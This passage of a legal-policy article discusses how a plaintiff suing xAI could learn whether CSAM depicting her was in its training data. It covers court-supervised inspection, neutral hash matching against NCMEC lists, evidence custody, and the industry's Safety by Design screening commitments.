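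Someone must then look at the possible matches. Police and prosecutors can do this in an investigation. Mithani describes NCMEC as the only group the federal government has authorised to handle CSAM, which makes it the natural choice for a civil case. C3P could supply hashes, and addresses where it has found the images. But it is a Canadian organisation, so it would probably need the authorities' agreement to review files from xAI's American servers. Thorn relies on authorised partners to check its detection software's results.

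### Inspection under court supervision

A court has already approved a way for outsiders to examine an AI company's training data without taking it away. In September 2024 the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors in the Northern District of California, agreed on a procedure that a magistrate judge adopted. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room and a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. Futurism reported that the plaintiffs' representatives could take notes but could not copy the data or bring in their own devices.

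Other litigants have borrowed this procedure, which resembles the rules for inspecting secret source code, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reported that in another case, a court ordered a developer to produce its training data and had the parties file the security arrangements under seal. xAI could therefore hardly argue that its trade secrets make inspection impossible.

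In a search for Jane Doe 1's images, her lawyers and experts should not browse the data themselves, as the authors' representatives could, because it may contain CSAM. The court could appoint a neutral expert to run the hash comparison on xAI's isolated computer, using hashes supplied directly by NCMEC. The expert could do this without opening any pictures or showing the hashes to xAI's staff. NCMEC or the police could then review any matches on the premises.

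This last step could follow federal criminal procedure, which requires abuse images to stay in the custody of the government or the court. Defence experts examine the images there, and a victim and her own experts can do the same with images of her. These rules don't govern civil suits, but a judge could write similar terms into an order.

Sampling would also be much less useful than in a copyright case. If a dataset contained 20 copies of Jane Doe 1's images, a random 1% sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them, so the expert would need to search the whole dataset. xAI might object to the cost, but hashing 2 billion pictures would take less than five days at an assumed rate of 5,000 a second. Finding old datasets and connecting them to particular models could take much longer.

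The order should also say what happens to a confirmed match. xAI would have to report the image and stop using it, but the court would still need the evidence. Since 2024, companies have had to preserve material connected with their NCMEC reports for a year, but a class action can last longer. The order could have the police or NCMEC hold the image, while xAI keeps the records showing when it collected the image and which model was trained on the dataset containing it.

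### What other developers promised to screen

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to child-safety principles called Safety by Design. Thorn organised the initiative with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology (Polgar, 2024). One principle is to keep illicit imagery out of training data, according to *How 'Safety by Design' principles aim to change the AI industry* (Lichtenstein and Downing, 2024). The companies also agreed to publish their progress.

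xAI did not join them. Thorn (2025) listed 11 participants the following March, after the AI image company Invoke had joined, and xAI was still absent. This doesn't show that xAI failed to screen its data, since a company can do so without signing anything. Nor does signing guarantee good screening. But the commitments were public seven months before xAI released Aurora, so its lawyers would find it hard to argue that nobody expected developers to check.

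Proper screening leaves records that could answer much of Jane Doe 1's question even if the pictures are gone. The log of a scan should give its date, the version of the dataset, the hash list and the threshold for a match. It should also record each match, what a reviewer decided and whether the file was removed before training. If, for example, a log showed that xAI found a catalogued image of her in 2024 and deleted it before training Aurora, that would prove xAI had held the image, but it would also be good evidence that Aurora was not trained on that copy.

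If xAI reported the match, NCMEC should also have a record of it. A report as sparse as Amazon's early ones might not identify the person in the image. It could still show that xAI had scanned some of its training data by a particular date, even if the company had since lost its own log.
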